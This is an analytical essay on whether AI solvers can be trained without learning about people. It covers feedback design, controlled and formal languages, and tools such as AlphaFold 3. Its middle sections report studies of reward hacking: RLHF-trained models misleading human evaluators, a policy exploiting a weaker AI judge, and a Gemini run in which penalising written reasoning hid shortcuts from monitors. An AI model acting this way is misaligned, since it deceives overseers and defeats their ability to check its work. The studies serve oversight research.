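SHRDLU had very little knowledge of people. Its rules for working out what "it" refers to were generalisations about how people talk, and strictly speaking they predicted what a speaker meant. A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks they owned, and it would answer questions about this correctly, but it had no information about how ownership affects people's behaviour. It is hard to see how SHRDLU could have used any of this to fool anyone.

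This was possible because the blocks cost nothing and never wear out, and nobody can get hurt, so a request leaves out little that matters. Nobody managed to extend the method to ordinary life, where requests leave out much more. Winograd gave up on it, and in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores he argued that understanding language depends on a background that nobody can spell out in full.

Controlled natural languages avoid the problem by restricting a natural language so that a program has less to interpret. The strictest ones give each sentence exactly one meaning. Naproche, a proof-checking system that Peter Koepke and colleagues developed at the University of Bonn, accepts mathematics that reads like a slightly stiff textbook. It parses the text by fixed rules, translates it into formal logic and passes the steps to an automatic theorem prover. The mathematical words mean only what the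 text defines them to mean, so an author could replace "prime" with a nonsense word throughout and the proofs would still check. The English is for human readers, and a solver behind such an interface would not need to learn from human writing.

A controlled language makes requests precise by fixing the meanings of its words, and the size of its vocabulary hardly matters. Basic English, which the linguist Charles Ogden published in 1930, has only 850 words, but they have their ordinary meanings, so a request in Basic English is about as vague as any other. Naproche is precise even though it lets writers define as many new words as they like. A small vocabulary also does little to limit the number of bits in a request, since eight words from a fixed list of 50 can carry up to 45 bits, slightly more than the bracket request. But a controlled language removes most of the slang, hedging and phrasing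 that reveal a writer's background, leaving mainly the choice of task as a clue.

Users pay for this by filling all the gaps themselves. Instead of asking for a light bracket that will not fail, the client has to give a maximum mass, a load, a number of years, a permitted amount of bending and a rule about sharp edges. The designers of the language could define "light" as under 200 grams, but then it means that for a lamp bracket and for a lorry part. (Having a language model turn the client's sentence into exact terms saves the effort, at the price of a second system that does know people.)

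The resemblance to English can also mislead. In Attempto Controlled English, a language from the University of Zurich, the sentence "A customer inserts a card with a code" means that the customer uses the code to insert the card. Most people would take it to mean that the card has a code, but to say that they have to write "a card that carries a code". In 1968 the linguist W. C. Watt called a restricted language "habitable" if its users can stay inside it without constantly thinking about its limits. A language that only looks like English makes this hard, because users' ordinary habits of speech keep leading them to write sentences that the program rejects or, worse, accepts but interprets differently. Mathematicians probably have the least trouble, since they already define their terms before using them. An engineer who has only ever said "light" may not know what number to give instead.

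## Human feedback on results and on reasoning

Once a system has a task, training it requires some way to judge its answers. Result feedback is a training signal that depends only on the answer, while process feedback depends on how the system reached it. For the bracket, a test rig could give result feedback by hanging a weight on the finished part and recording how far it bends. An engineer who reads the system's calculations and marks down a careless step gives process feedback. In a formal proof the steps are the answer, so a proof assistant that checks every step still gives result feedback.

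How much a verdict reveals about the judge depends on how much it matters who is judging. Let V be the verdict, J the facts about the judge, X the task and A everything the system submits. The information that the verdict carries about the judge is

I(J; V | X, A) = H(V | X, A) − H(V | X, A, J)

Suppose a reader has seen the task and the submission. The two terms on the right are the reader's uncertainty about the verdict before and after learning about the judge. If 99 judges in 100 would give the same verdict, the first term is only about 0.08 bits, so the reader can't learn more than that about the judge from the verdict. If judges would split evenly, the reader can learn up to one bit. People are likely to agree about whether a bracket snapped and disagree about whether a calculation was careless. The engineer who marks ten steps also gives ten verdicts instead of one.

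When a program grades the answers, a solver can learn the rules that somebody chose for it, such as a limit of two millimetres on how far the bracket may bend. The solver can't learn more about people from the grades than those rules contain, however many answers the program grades. A human judge has no such short list of rules, so a solver can always learn more from a human's grades.

### A made-up factor of ten

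Garrabrant and Shah reached this distinction during their 2021 conversation, and Shah said afterwards that he had not appreciated it before. He had started by claiming that how much a system models people depends much more on its task than on the source of the feedback. They were discussing iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and developers train a new system to reproduce the combined result. Shah thought this could produce an excellent physics system that knew little about people.

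Garrabrant objected that the people in such a scheme also have to oversee the reasoning, which brings in a lot of information about people even when the task doesn't. Shah made the point more strongly. He said that feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, but nobody has a correct, human-independent way to judge reasoning, so feedback on reasoning will contain a lot of information about the judges, and the system will pick it up. He guessed that this would increase the human information in a physics system about tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because the task is already about people.

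These guesses fit Shah's main claim better than they might seem to. Suppose sales tasks carry a million bits about people and physics tasks carry a hundred. Process feedback would then add ten thousand bits to the sales system and only nine hundred to the physics system. The physics system would still know far less about people, but it would have lost most of the ignorance its makers were relying on.

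Garrabrant agreed that the amount of information barely changes for a sales system, but he thought process feedback still brings a system closer to manipulation. A system trained to reason in ways people approve of has a legitimate reason to think about its overseers, and he saw no hope that an inspector could tell this apart from thinking about how to fool them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), gives some support to this by proving that an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user can sometimes do best by keeping information from the user. For instance, if the user makes more mistakes when they see everything, the assistant may help by showing them less. An inspector who catches a system hiding something therefore can't conclude that it is hostile.

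Feedback on reasoning may not have to be so human. Garrabrant suggested that iterated distillation and amplification, done properly, should work almost as well with well-intentioned aliens in place of the people, at least for physics. The overseers would follow strict procedures and leave their personalities out of it. Donald Hobson, the listener who had objected to mutual information, replied that some information would leak through side channels even if the people were only solving equations. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but hoped that a system could become useful before the leaks mattered. His hope seems reasonable for equations, where judges have little discretion in deciding whether one line follows from the last. But a program can usually check that too, so strict procedures help most on tasks that have the least need for human judges.

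Developers could also drop process feedback by having overseers write down only results, or by replacing the overseers with a program. Garrabrant guessed that the people most excited about these training schemes would lose their enthusiasm if developers did that, and Shah said he would too. Without being told how to reason, a system has to discover how through something like evolution, and its methods may be hard to understand. Garrabrant considers this risk different in kind from the risk of manipulation and wants people to study both. Shah ended the conversation slightly more interested in avoiding human models, but he still thought iterated distillation and amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

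### The independent audit

Human models also affect how far people can trust their own checks on a system. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of using AI to design a transit system for a new city. The designers test their AI on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking network, with metrics and arguments to support it. The designers must then decide whether to use the AI for the real city.

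Kumar and Garrabrant think this depends on whether the AI has a human model. If it does, the network may be suited partly to passengers and partly to winning approval, and the designers can't easily tell which, because they judge it by whether they approve. If it doesn't, their approval is better evidence that the network is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score is better evidence of what a student knows if the student studied the material rather than past papers.

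The argument can be written with Bayes' rule:

P(good | approved) / P(bad | approved) = [P(approved | good) / P(approved | bad)] × [P(good) / P(bad)]

Suppose the designers approve 95% of good networks, and 20% of bad ones when the flaws are accidental. Approval then multiplies the odds that a network is good by 4.75. If the AI can predict which flaws the designers overlook, they might approve 80% of its bad networks, and approval would multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

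The last term in the formula also matters, and it weakens the audit argument in the transit example. An AI that knows nothing about passengers may put stations where nobody wants to go. If only one in ten of its networks is good, approval raises the chance that a network is good from 10% to about 35%. If an AI with a human model gets four in five right, approval raises the chance from 80% to 83%. Approval is much better evidence in the first case, but anyone who has to build one of the approved networks should still choose the second AI's. The audit argument is more persuasive for a task like proving a theorem, where a solver needs to know little about people to do well.

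Even a system without human models doesn't escape the problem entirely. If the designers reject a strange network and then debug the AI that produced it, they favour versions of the AI whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop" optimisation. They think it is much weaker than the pressure inside training, because it happens only when somebody carries out an audit. Twenty audits, each ending in a yes or a no, supply at most 20 bits, while a training run can include millions of verdicts. (Choosing among finished outputs has a similar effect, which can build up over a long series.)

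### Christiano on hiding people from the system

Paul Christiano proposed withholding facts about people so that honest answers become easier to learn than predictions of what a human would say. He analysed the idea in 2021 and mostly argued against it.

One danger Christiano considered is that a system already has a model of humans and reuses it to answer questions. This couldn't happen if the system had no information about people, but he expected some to leak in, because man-made objects reveal which concepts their makers find natural. The system could then use whatever it had picked up. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

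The other danger exists even if nothing leaks. Suppose a system tracks a laboratory as a set of atom positions, and people ask it whether a sample is contaminated. It has to translate its description of the world into theirs. People grade its answers by what they believe, which depends on what their instruments show. The system could learn to report whether the sample is contaminated, or what people looking at those instruments would believe. Both fit the grades equally well as long as the instruments are right. Hiding facts about people doesn't help, because the questions and grades already contain enough information to work out how people see the world.

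This danger arises only when the system has to answer in human terms. "Contaminated" is a human category, because people decide which substances count as contaminants and in what amounts. A solver that only submits proofs to Lean's kernel never has to learn such categories from people's answers, although people chose the definitions in the statements it proves.

Christiano also worried more broadly about "security through obscurity", the engineers' term for a defence that fails once the attacker learns how it works. He didn't want safety to depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. Cryptographers try to build systems that stay secure even if everything except a secret key is public. They can replace a key that leaks, but nobody can replace human psychology. Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people, and said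 he might return to hiding information only if other approaches failed. His worry seems most serious for a system that humans grade for years, since each grade gives it another clue about them. A solver of limited ability that gets its grades from a program receives much less information about people.

It would also be hard to find out whether the hiding had worked. Developers could train a second program to extract facts about people from the solver's internal states, and keep adjusting the solver until the second program fails. According to a comment on Christiano's analysis, this only works if the second program doesn't already know the facts. If the secret were a random number, developers could repeat the training with different numbers and see whether the program finds each one, but they can't change the facts about people to run the same test.

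### Models that learn their judges

Experiments with language models show that training can teach a model what its judges will accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. RLHF rewards a model for answers that score well on an automatic stand-in for human approval. The researchers then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program.

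After the training, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. When both the trained model and the original got a problem wrong, people accepted 47.9% of the trained model's programs and 29.6% of the original's. People also accepted more wrong answers about the passages, with the share rising from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they were not putting in less effort.

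The people who judged the answers about passages had to decide only which answer was right, so officially they judged results. But they read the model's argument first, and the trained model had become better at inventing convincing evidence and keeping its story consistent. Judges who rely on a model's reasoning to decide whether its answer is right are, in practice, partly judging the reasoning too.

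The programming experiment is more surprising because no person graded the programs during training. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators relied on about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. This result feedback was automatic, but the model still learned to write programs that fooled people. Some incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, none of which had appeared in training. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, while the original model's attempt passed 58.3%.

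Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write, but it need not have learned anything about people. A program that handles easy inputs and fails on hard ones will look correct to anyone who tries only easy inputs. The training signal missed the same failures as the evaluators, so their check wasn't independent, and a solver that knew nothing about people could have ended up with the same programs under that reward. Keeping a solver ignorant of people therefore protects an audit only if the training signal doesn't share the auditors' weaknesses.

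The evaluators in the same study also seem to have made many of the same mistakes. Their verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes were unrelated, two evaluators would agree only because both were partly right, and the correlation between them would be about 0.49 squared, or 0.24. Shared mistakes are the easiest for a system to exploit, because the same flaw is likely to get past whichever evaluator checks its work.

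When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, the models misled people much less. The question-answering model's explanations became unconvincing, because the reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the answer, but it is better than evaluators being confident in a wrong one.

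The models in that study had only seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but newer and stronger ones behave similarly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics. A smaller Gemini model read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. After a while the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with whether the answers were right. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

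Kenton and colleagues then tried debate, in which the model also plays a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. This kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when a program compared the final answer with the correct one. But the critic could learn the judge's weaknesses too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing very long arguments, which the judge favoured. Since the judge was an AI, the experiment doesn't show that the model learned anything new about people.

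Evidence about feedback on reasoning itself comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the model kept taking them, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over its course. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

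The model may have learned only to avoid certain words, which hardly requires understanding its overseers. Still, feedback on its reasoning made that reasoning a worse guide to what it was doing. That is a problem for Garrabrant's inspector, who has to recognise forbidden thoughts.

These experiments all used general language models, which had learned a great deal about people before any judge graded them. The experiments therefore can't show whether verdicts alone would give a human-blind solver a model of people, but they do show that a system can exploit a judge's weaknesses without anybody intending it.

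### What checkers and simulators can replace

An automatic checker can replace a human judge when a program can recognise a right answer. Lean's kernel does this for proofs, and a stress calculation does it for much of what matters in a bracket. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some technical results from research on human feedback might still apply if an algorithm supplied the feedback. In Kenton's experiment, the checker also gave the best accuracy, so replacing the judge did not reduce it.

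Hobson's rule of thumb in the 2021 conversation was that if an AI can learn a task by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, then a computer with unlimited power could solve it by brute force. Trying every possibility only works if somebody has written down exactly what counts as success. Garrabrant hoped that people could turn questions about building a quantum computer into mathematics of this kind. He did not know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning, and called the problem super hard.

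Simulators let a program grade more kinds of results, but some simulators have to include a model of human behavior. Simulating a bracket takes only mechanics, while simulating a transit network requires rules for how passengers choose between a bus and a tram. The solver will learn those rules if they affect its reward. It would then have learned something about how people travel, but that is very different from learning what a transit official overlooks.

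Developers also have to be careful with checkers. The two simple tests in Wen's experiment were a bad checker. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with the answer checker had a larger gap between their rewards on training problems and on new ones than models trained with the AI judge, so developers have to test these models on new problems. A checker can also work perfectly and still apply the wrong standard if someone made a mistake in specifying what to check.

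Some work has nothing to check it against. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples. A program can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving, and it can calculate a bridge's cost and strength but not determine how much extra safety is worth paying for. Developers can leave these judgements to people and keep them out of the training signal, but then the solver won't get better at making them.

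A result checker also can't detect whether a system did something dangerous on the way to a correct answer, so people or other programs have to examine the reasoning. They can do so without feeding their verdicts back into training, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping inspection separate from training avoids most of the leakage that Shah and Garrabrant attributed to process feedback. Some remains because an inspector who finds something alarming will want the developers to change the system, and the developers will probably keep the first version that no longer alarms the inspector.

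## Scientific systems that take data instead of instructions

Shah gave AlphaFold as an example of superhuman scientific work done without information from humans. It needs neither human judges nor human language. Users enter a protein's sequence and get back a predicted structure. Chemists and logicians use other programs in much the same way. People can evidently get hard technical work done without writing a request, but each of these programs works only for the kind of question its makers had in mind.

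### Getting a structure from AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. On its public server, the user fills in a form. According to the European Bioinformatics Institute's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server*, the user pastes in each protein as a string of letters, picks any ligands (small molecules that may bind to it) from a list, and sets the number of copies.

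People who run the software themselves put the same information in a file. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the software's introductory documentation, includes a sample file. Its core looks like this, with the sequence cut short:

```
"protein": {
  "id": ["A", "B"],
  "sequence": "GMRESYANENQFGFK..."
}
```

A and B are the names of two copies of the same protein, which starts with the amino acids glycine (G), methionine (M) and arginine (R). According to EMBL-EBI, the server always tries to model all the interactions between the molecules in a job, so the user doesn't need to include a question in the file about whether the copies bind to each other.

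A few minutes later the server returns five predicted structures. Each lists the coordinates of every atom, which a viewing program turns into a three-dimensional picture. Every atom also has a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Abramson and colleagues colour atoms blue above 90, cyan from 70 to 90, yellow from 50 to 70 and orange below 50. In their example the loose ends of the chains have low scores, so a user shouldn't rely much on where those ends point.

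Other scores cover larger parts of the structure. The pTM score rates the whole structure and the ipTM score rates how its parts fit together. *output format*, a page of documentation from a modified copy of the software, treats an ipTM above 0.8 as a confident prediction and one below 0.6 as a probable failure. The server ranks its five structures by

0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

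where disorder is the fraction of the structure without a fixed shape, and clash is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. In a sample result from EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server*, ipTM and pTM are both 0.91, disorder is 0.18 and there is no clash, so the score is 1.0.

That sample has four chains, and the prediction for the last two is confident even though their ipTM together, only 0.1, looks like a failure. Each of these chains has a pTM of just 0.03 on its own, which is typical of very small molecules because the measure is so strict for them. A separate score, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far off one part is when another is lined up correctly. For these two chains it is as low as 0.92 ångströms, less than the length of a typical chemical bond. AlphaFold's users don't have to write a request, but they do have to learn how to interpret these scores.

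### A molecule, a protein and a logic problem

SMILES is a format for writing a molecule as a line of text:

```
CC(=O)O
```

Each letter stands for an atom, and atoms next to each other are bonded. The parentheses enclose a branch, and the equals sign is a double bond. The first carbon is bonded to a second, which has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another. This molecule is acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The format leaves out most hydrogens because a program can work out where they go.

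FASTA is the usual format for protein and DNA sequences:

```
>enzyme for Maria, second try
DEEP
```

The second line is a chain of aspartic acid (D), two glutamic acids (E) and proline (P). It has four amino acids, the minimum the AlphaFold server accepts for a protein. The first line is a label that can contain any text, so anyone who wants to keep information about people out of a solver's input should delete it first. AlphaFold 3's files have similar fields for a job name and, according to *json specification*, an optional description in words. Abramson and colleagues mention only sequences, chemical modifications and ligands as inputs for a prediction, so these labels presumably never reach the network.

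DIMACS is a format for logic problems:

```
p cnf 2 2
1 2 0
-1 2 0
```

The top line says that there are two variables and two conditions. Each of the other lines is a condition that ends in 0, and a minus sign means "not". The first condition is that variable 1 or variable 2 is true, and the second is that variable 1 is false or variable 2 is true. A solver has to find values that satisfy every condition, or report that there are none. Here variable 2 must be true, and variable 1 can be true or false.

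### Where the question went

None of these inputs contains a question, because the makers of each system settled the question in advance. For a trained system, this can be written as a formula. Developers look for a function f that makes the total

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer to it, and L measures how far the system's answer is from the right one. For AlphaFold 3, the inputs are sets of molecules. Most of the right answers are structures that researchers measured in the laboratory and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. No input contains the question "What structure do these molecules form?" That question comes from the choice of examples and of L, so a user only has to specify the molecules.

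EMBL-EBI's *How does AlphaFold 3 work?* compares AlphaFold 3 with image generators, which learn to turn random noise into a picture that fits a text description. AlphaFold 3 learns to turn noise into a structure that fits a sequence. Logic solvers need no training because programmers write the question into the code.

Human intentions still shape these systems, but through their designers rather than their users. For example, many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 tended to predict neat structures there that don't exist. Its predecessor drew these stretches as loose ribbons, which are easy to recognise. Abramson and colleagues therefore added some of the older system's predictions to the training data, so that the new one would draw ribbons too. They based this choice on what people find useful in a picture, but the network learned from it only how to draw loose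 stretches of protein, not anything about the people who look at them.

This arrangement suits a human-blind solver. The designers convey their purposes once, through data they can inspect before training, and the amount of data doesn't grow with the number of users. The right answers also come mostly from measurements and don't depend on anyone's approval.

### Questions that do not fit the form

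Users can't ask such a system for anything its designers didn't plan for. AlphaFold 3 predicts static structures like those in the Protein Data Bank, and a user can't ask how a protein moves. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs bind to, is open on its own and closed when it holds a ligand. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases, and a biologist who knows the unbound protein is open has no way to ask for that shape.

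Even a small change to the question can require more training. Chemists often know which pocket of a protein a drug sits in, but the standard AlphaFold 3 has no input for this. To test how much the information would help, Abramson and colleagues had to add an input and train the model further. How strongly the drug binds is a separate question. Boltz-2, which Blevins and Quigley (2025) discuss in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, predicts binding strength as well as structure.

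Users can sometimes get around the limits. The previous version, AlphaFold 2, was originally built to predict the structure of single proteins, but people soon found that simple changes to the input made it predict how two proteins bind. One trick was to join the two with a long flexible linker, so that the program treated them as one protein. This worked because predicting how two proteins bind is very similar to predicting how one folds. No such trick will make AlphaFold 3 design an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic at 30 degrees and below a certain cost.

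*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, which was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins by hiding parts of each protein's description and having the model fill them in. A user can then supply whatever they know about a protein and let ESM3 complete the rest. It can predict a structure from a sequence alone or design a sequence from a structure alone. There are seven kinds of input, so even if each is either complete or empty, a user can choose among 128 (2^7) combinations without writing any instructions.

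### How words came back

ESM3 accepts keywords for a protein's function as one of its inputs. In one test, Hayes and colleagues gave it the active site of trypsin, a digestive enzyme, and keywords for trypsin, and asked for a protein a third shorter. ESM3 kept the active site and the overall fold, although only the keywords had specified the fold. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the model, gives an example about plastic waste in its announcement, *ESM3*. The prompt combines the active site of an enzyme that breaks down the plastic PET with a keyword for a family of enzymes. It doesn't include temperature or cost, and ESM3 has no input for either.

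These keywords come from human-written descriptions in two biological databases, but they preserve very little of the writing. A program cuts the descriptions into 68,103 single words and pairs of words, discards the rest of the word order, and compresses the keywords for each amino acid into eight numbers between 0 and 255 (Hayes 2025, supplement to the journal version). ESM3 learns which numbers go with which proteins, so it could learn that certain numbers go with enzymes that cut other proteins. But it gets no sentences from which to learn how people talk or what they want enzymes for.

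Newer systems take full sentences. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) describes Pinal, a model trained on about 1.7 billion protein-text pairs to design proteins from written descriptions. *InstructPro* (2025) combines a written instruction with a SMILES string for the molecule that the new protein should bind. Its successor, *InstructPro2* (2026), also accepts data on antigens, the molecules that antibodies recognise.

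Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, give the clearest reason for bringing language back. Developers usually have to build a separate input for every property a user might want to control, which limits what any one model can do. Their model, Prompteina, instead takes a text prompt, along with the protein's length and, where relevant, its target's structure. It beat the other models on 15 of 18 tests of structural properties. In the laboratory, nine of 89 designs bound to GM2A, a protein involved in a rare disease. Nobody had previously reported a designed binder for GM2A.

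But most of this probably didn't require language. To make the training captions, Lee and colleagues collected up to 59 annotations for each protein and had a large language model turn selected annotations into prose. A form with 59 fields could hold much of the same information more reliably. In a sample of 80, about a tenth of what the captions stated didn't match the annotations. Exact inputs also still have an advantage where they exist. RFdiffusion, an older model, lets users label each amino acid with the kind of structure it should belong to. The correlation between the number of sheets (flat regions made of parallel strands) that users request and the number they get is 0.82 for RFdiffusion and 0.64 for Prompteina.

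A form also makes its limits obvious. If there is no field for cost, the user knows the system can't take cost into account. With a text box, the user can type "cheap to make" and get a protein without knowing whether the words had any effect.

A human-blind design requires giving up a lot. Prompteina processes prompts with two general language models from the Qwen3 family, which were trained on human writing. The part that builds the protein trains only on captions about proteins, so its training doesn't reward using most of what Qwen3 learned about people. The whole system still isn't human-blind, and in the GM2A experiment another language model wrote the prompts.

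Some 2026 models combine many sciences with text. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) presents SciReasoner, which handles proteins, DNA, small molecules and crystals. It also answers biomedical questions in prose, which specialist models can't do. This task requires language because the answers are text.

*Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) describes a single model trained on proteins, molecules, reactions and materials, all written in one "scientific grammar". Its tasks include designing ligands and planning how to synthesise a molecule. So a model can cover several sciences while its tasks stay in technical notation. However, the project further trained an existing model, so it doesn't show that technical notation alone would have been enough.

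### What technical data reveal about people

Technical data can contain information about the people who produced them. Blevins and Quigley took molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug research, and trained a simple program to predict which of 1,815 prolific authors had published each one from its structure alone. The program's top prediction was correct 27% of the time, and the correct author was among its top five 60% of the time, compared with 0.03% and 0.15% for guessing without the structure. The structure reduced the uncertainty about the author from about 10.9 bits to about 5.3 bits.

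The two researchers then predicted whether a molecule would affect a given protein, using only the protein's name and the first program's guesses about the author. These predictions scored 0.652, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of program scored 0.656 when it was given the molecule's structure instead of the guesses about the author. Blevins and Quigley conclude that models can do well by learning who works on what, with little chemistry. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

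Their result may exaggerate how much models rely on authors. The guesses about authors still contained much of the molecule's structure, enough for Blevins and Quigley to recover many structural features, so the second program may have been doing some chemistry indirectly. The first program needed the authors' names as labels, but even without them a solver could learn that molecules of a certain style tend to work on certain proteins. That pattern comes from chemists' habits, and a solver can learn it just as it can learn a chess composer's liking for quiet moves.

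The sample file for AlphaFold 3 probably contains such a trace too. Cells start nearly every protein with methionine, but the one in this file has a glycine before the methionine. The glycine is most likely left over from a purification tag, such as a histidine tag, that somebody cut off.

The choice of what to submit also reveals something. Anyone who enters the sequence of GM2A is probably interested in the disease it is linked to, and a list of candidate drugs would suggest a research project. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes for proteins, so if they were all equally likely, picking one would convey about 14 bits. A system trained only on structures could make little of them, since it has never encountered diseases or patients. Running AlphaFold 3 doesn't change its network either, so a query leaves nothing behind there unless developers later train on it. (A system that learns from a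 long series of submissions is a different matter.)

The server has one safeguard against misuse of its answers. It can reject sequences that closely resemble those of certain viruses by comparing them with a restricted list. People judge what could be misused when they write the list, so the network needs no model of humans to enforce it.

### From one question to many

Designers can let a system handle several kinds of problem by adding a label for the task. Choosing one of six tasks takes about 2.6 bits, and the label reveals hardly anything else about the user. This should work for any tasks that designers can list in advance, if they supply examples and a measure of success for each. Such a list could cover a good deal of routine chemistry. It doesn't help researchers whose problems aren't on it, and those are often the problems people would most want a very powerful solver for.

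Logic solvers are a better precedent for breadth, because people can translate many kinds of problems into the one question they answer. A school could let variable 1 mean that chemistry is on Monday and variable 2 that it is on Tuesday, add a condition for every clash between classes, and get back a timetable. The solver receives only the numbers, and the school keeps the list of what they mean. In 2016, mathematicians used a logic solver to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but that no such colouring exists once 7,825 is included.

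In both cases someone had to translate the problem into a finite list of yes-or-no variables. Many problems in mathematics and engineering can't be expressed this way, or only at an enormous size. A general solver would need a richer input language, in which users could state questions its designers never thought of. English is one such language, but formal languages can do this too, and they don't require the solver to learn how people talk.

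## Formal specifications as the only way to set a task

A formal specification contains the question itself, whereas a data file for AlphaFold only supplies the inputs to one fixed question. For example, adding `∧ Prime (p + 2)` to the end of the Lean version of Euclid's theorem turns it into the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. A user can ask this new question without retraining or extending the system.

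A formal language can even express subjects that are newer than the language. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013. A few years later, Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze began to develop a field called condensed mathematics. By 2022, a group of volunteers had defined the field's main objects in Lean by building them from older concepts, and had checked one of its central theorems.

Formal specifications therefore attract people who want a solver to be both general and ignorant of people.

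### Four kinds of specification

| Kind | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem to prove | `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ a b c d : ℕ, a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 = n` | Every natural number is the sum of four squares. |
| Conditions on a program's input and output | `requires n >= 0 ensures r*r <= n < (r+1)*(r+1)` | Given a whole number n that isn't negative, return its square root, rounded down. |
| A temporal logic rule about behaviour over time | `G (hot → F[0,5] open)` | Whenever the tank is too hot, the valve opens within five seconds. |
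| An objective with constraints | `minimise ρLbt subject to 6FL/(bt²) ≤ S` | Make the bracket as light as possible while keeping the stress at or below S. |

How a program checks an answer depends on the kind of task. Lean's kernel checks a proof of the theorem. The square-root conditions are written in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. Checking the valve rule also requires a mathematical model of the tank, because nobody can prove how a valve will behave without assumptions about how it works. A program can easily check that a design for the bracket keeps the stress low enough, but showing that no lighter design would meet the same limit requires a proof.

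### A molecule that binds a protein, is cheap and is not toxic

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that binds thrombin, can be made cheaply and is not toxic. Thrombin is an enzyme that makes blood clot, and drugs that block it help prevent strokes.

The molecule and the protein are easy to make exact. A SMILES string describes the molecule, and a program can check that every atom has a permitted number of bonds and that the total mass is below some limit. Thrombin has a known sequence and structure. "Binds" has an exact definition too, the dissociation constant

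K = [P][M] / [PM]

where the brackets stand for the concentrations of free protein, free molecule and the two bound together, once the mixture has settled. The smaller K is, the tighter the molecule binds. The chemist might ask for at most 10 nanomolar at 37 degrees.

No program can read K directly off a molecule's structure, so somebody has to measure or simulate it. Simulators usually estimate binding energy, and even good ones are often wrong by about one kilocalorie per mole, which at body temperature changes K by a factor of five. A careful chemist would therefore ask for a simulated value of 2 nanomolar to be fairly sure that the real value is no more than 10. This makes the condition exact again, but it now describes a program's output rather than a molecule's behaviour.

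A program also has to calculate the cost. It can search for a series of reactions that starts from chemicals on sale and add up the prices, if somebody supplies a catalogue, a list of permitted reactions and their usual yields. The yields matter a lot, since five steps at 80% each leave only about a third of the material. "Under 50 euros a gram according to this catalogue" is an exact requirement, but it will be out of date within months and ignores wages and waste disposal.

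Toxicity has no agreed definition. Exterminators have used warfarin as rat poison since the late 1940s, and doctors have prescribed it to prevent blood clots since the 1950s. Whether a substance counts as toxic depends on the dose, the patient and how bad the disease is. Anything that blocks thrombin prevents clots and, for the same reason, makes people bleed more.

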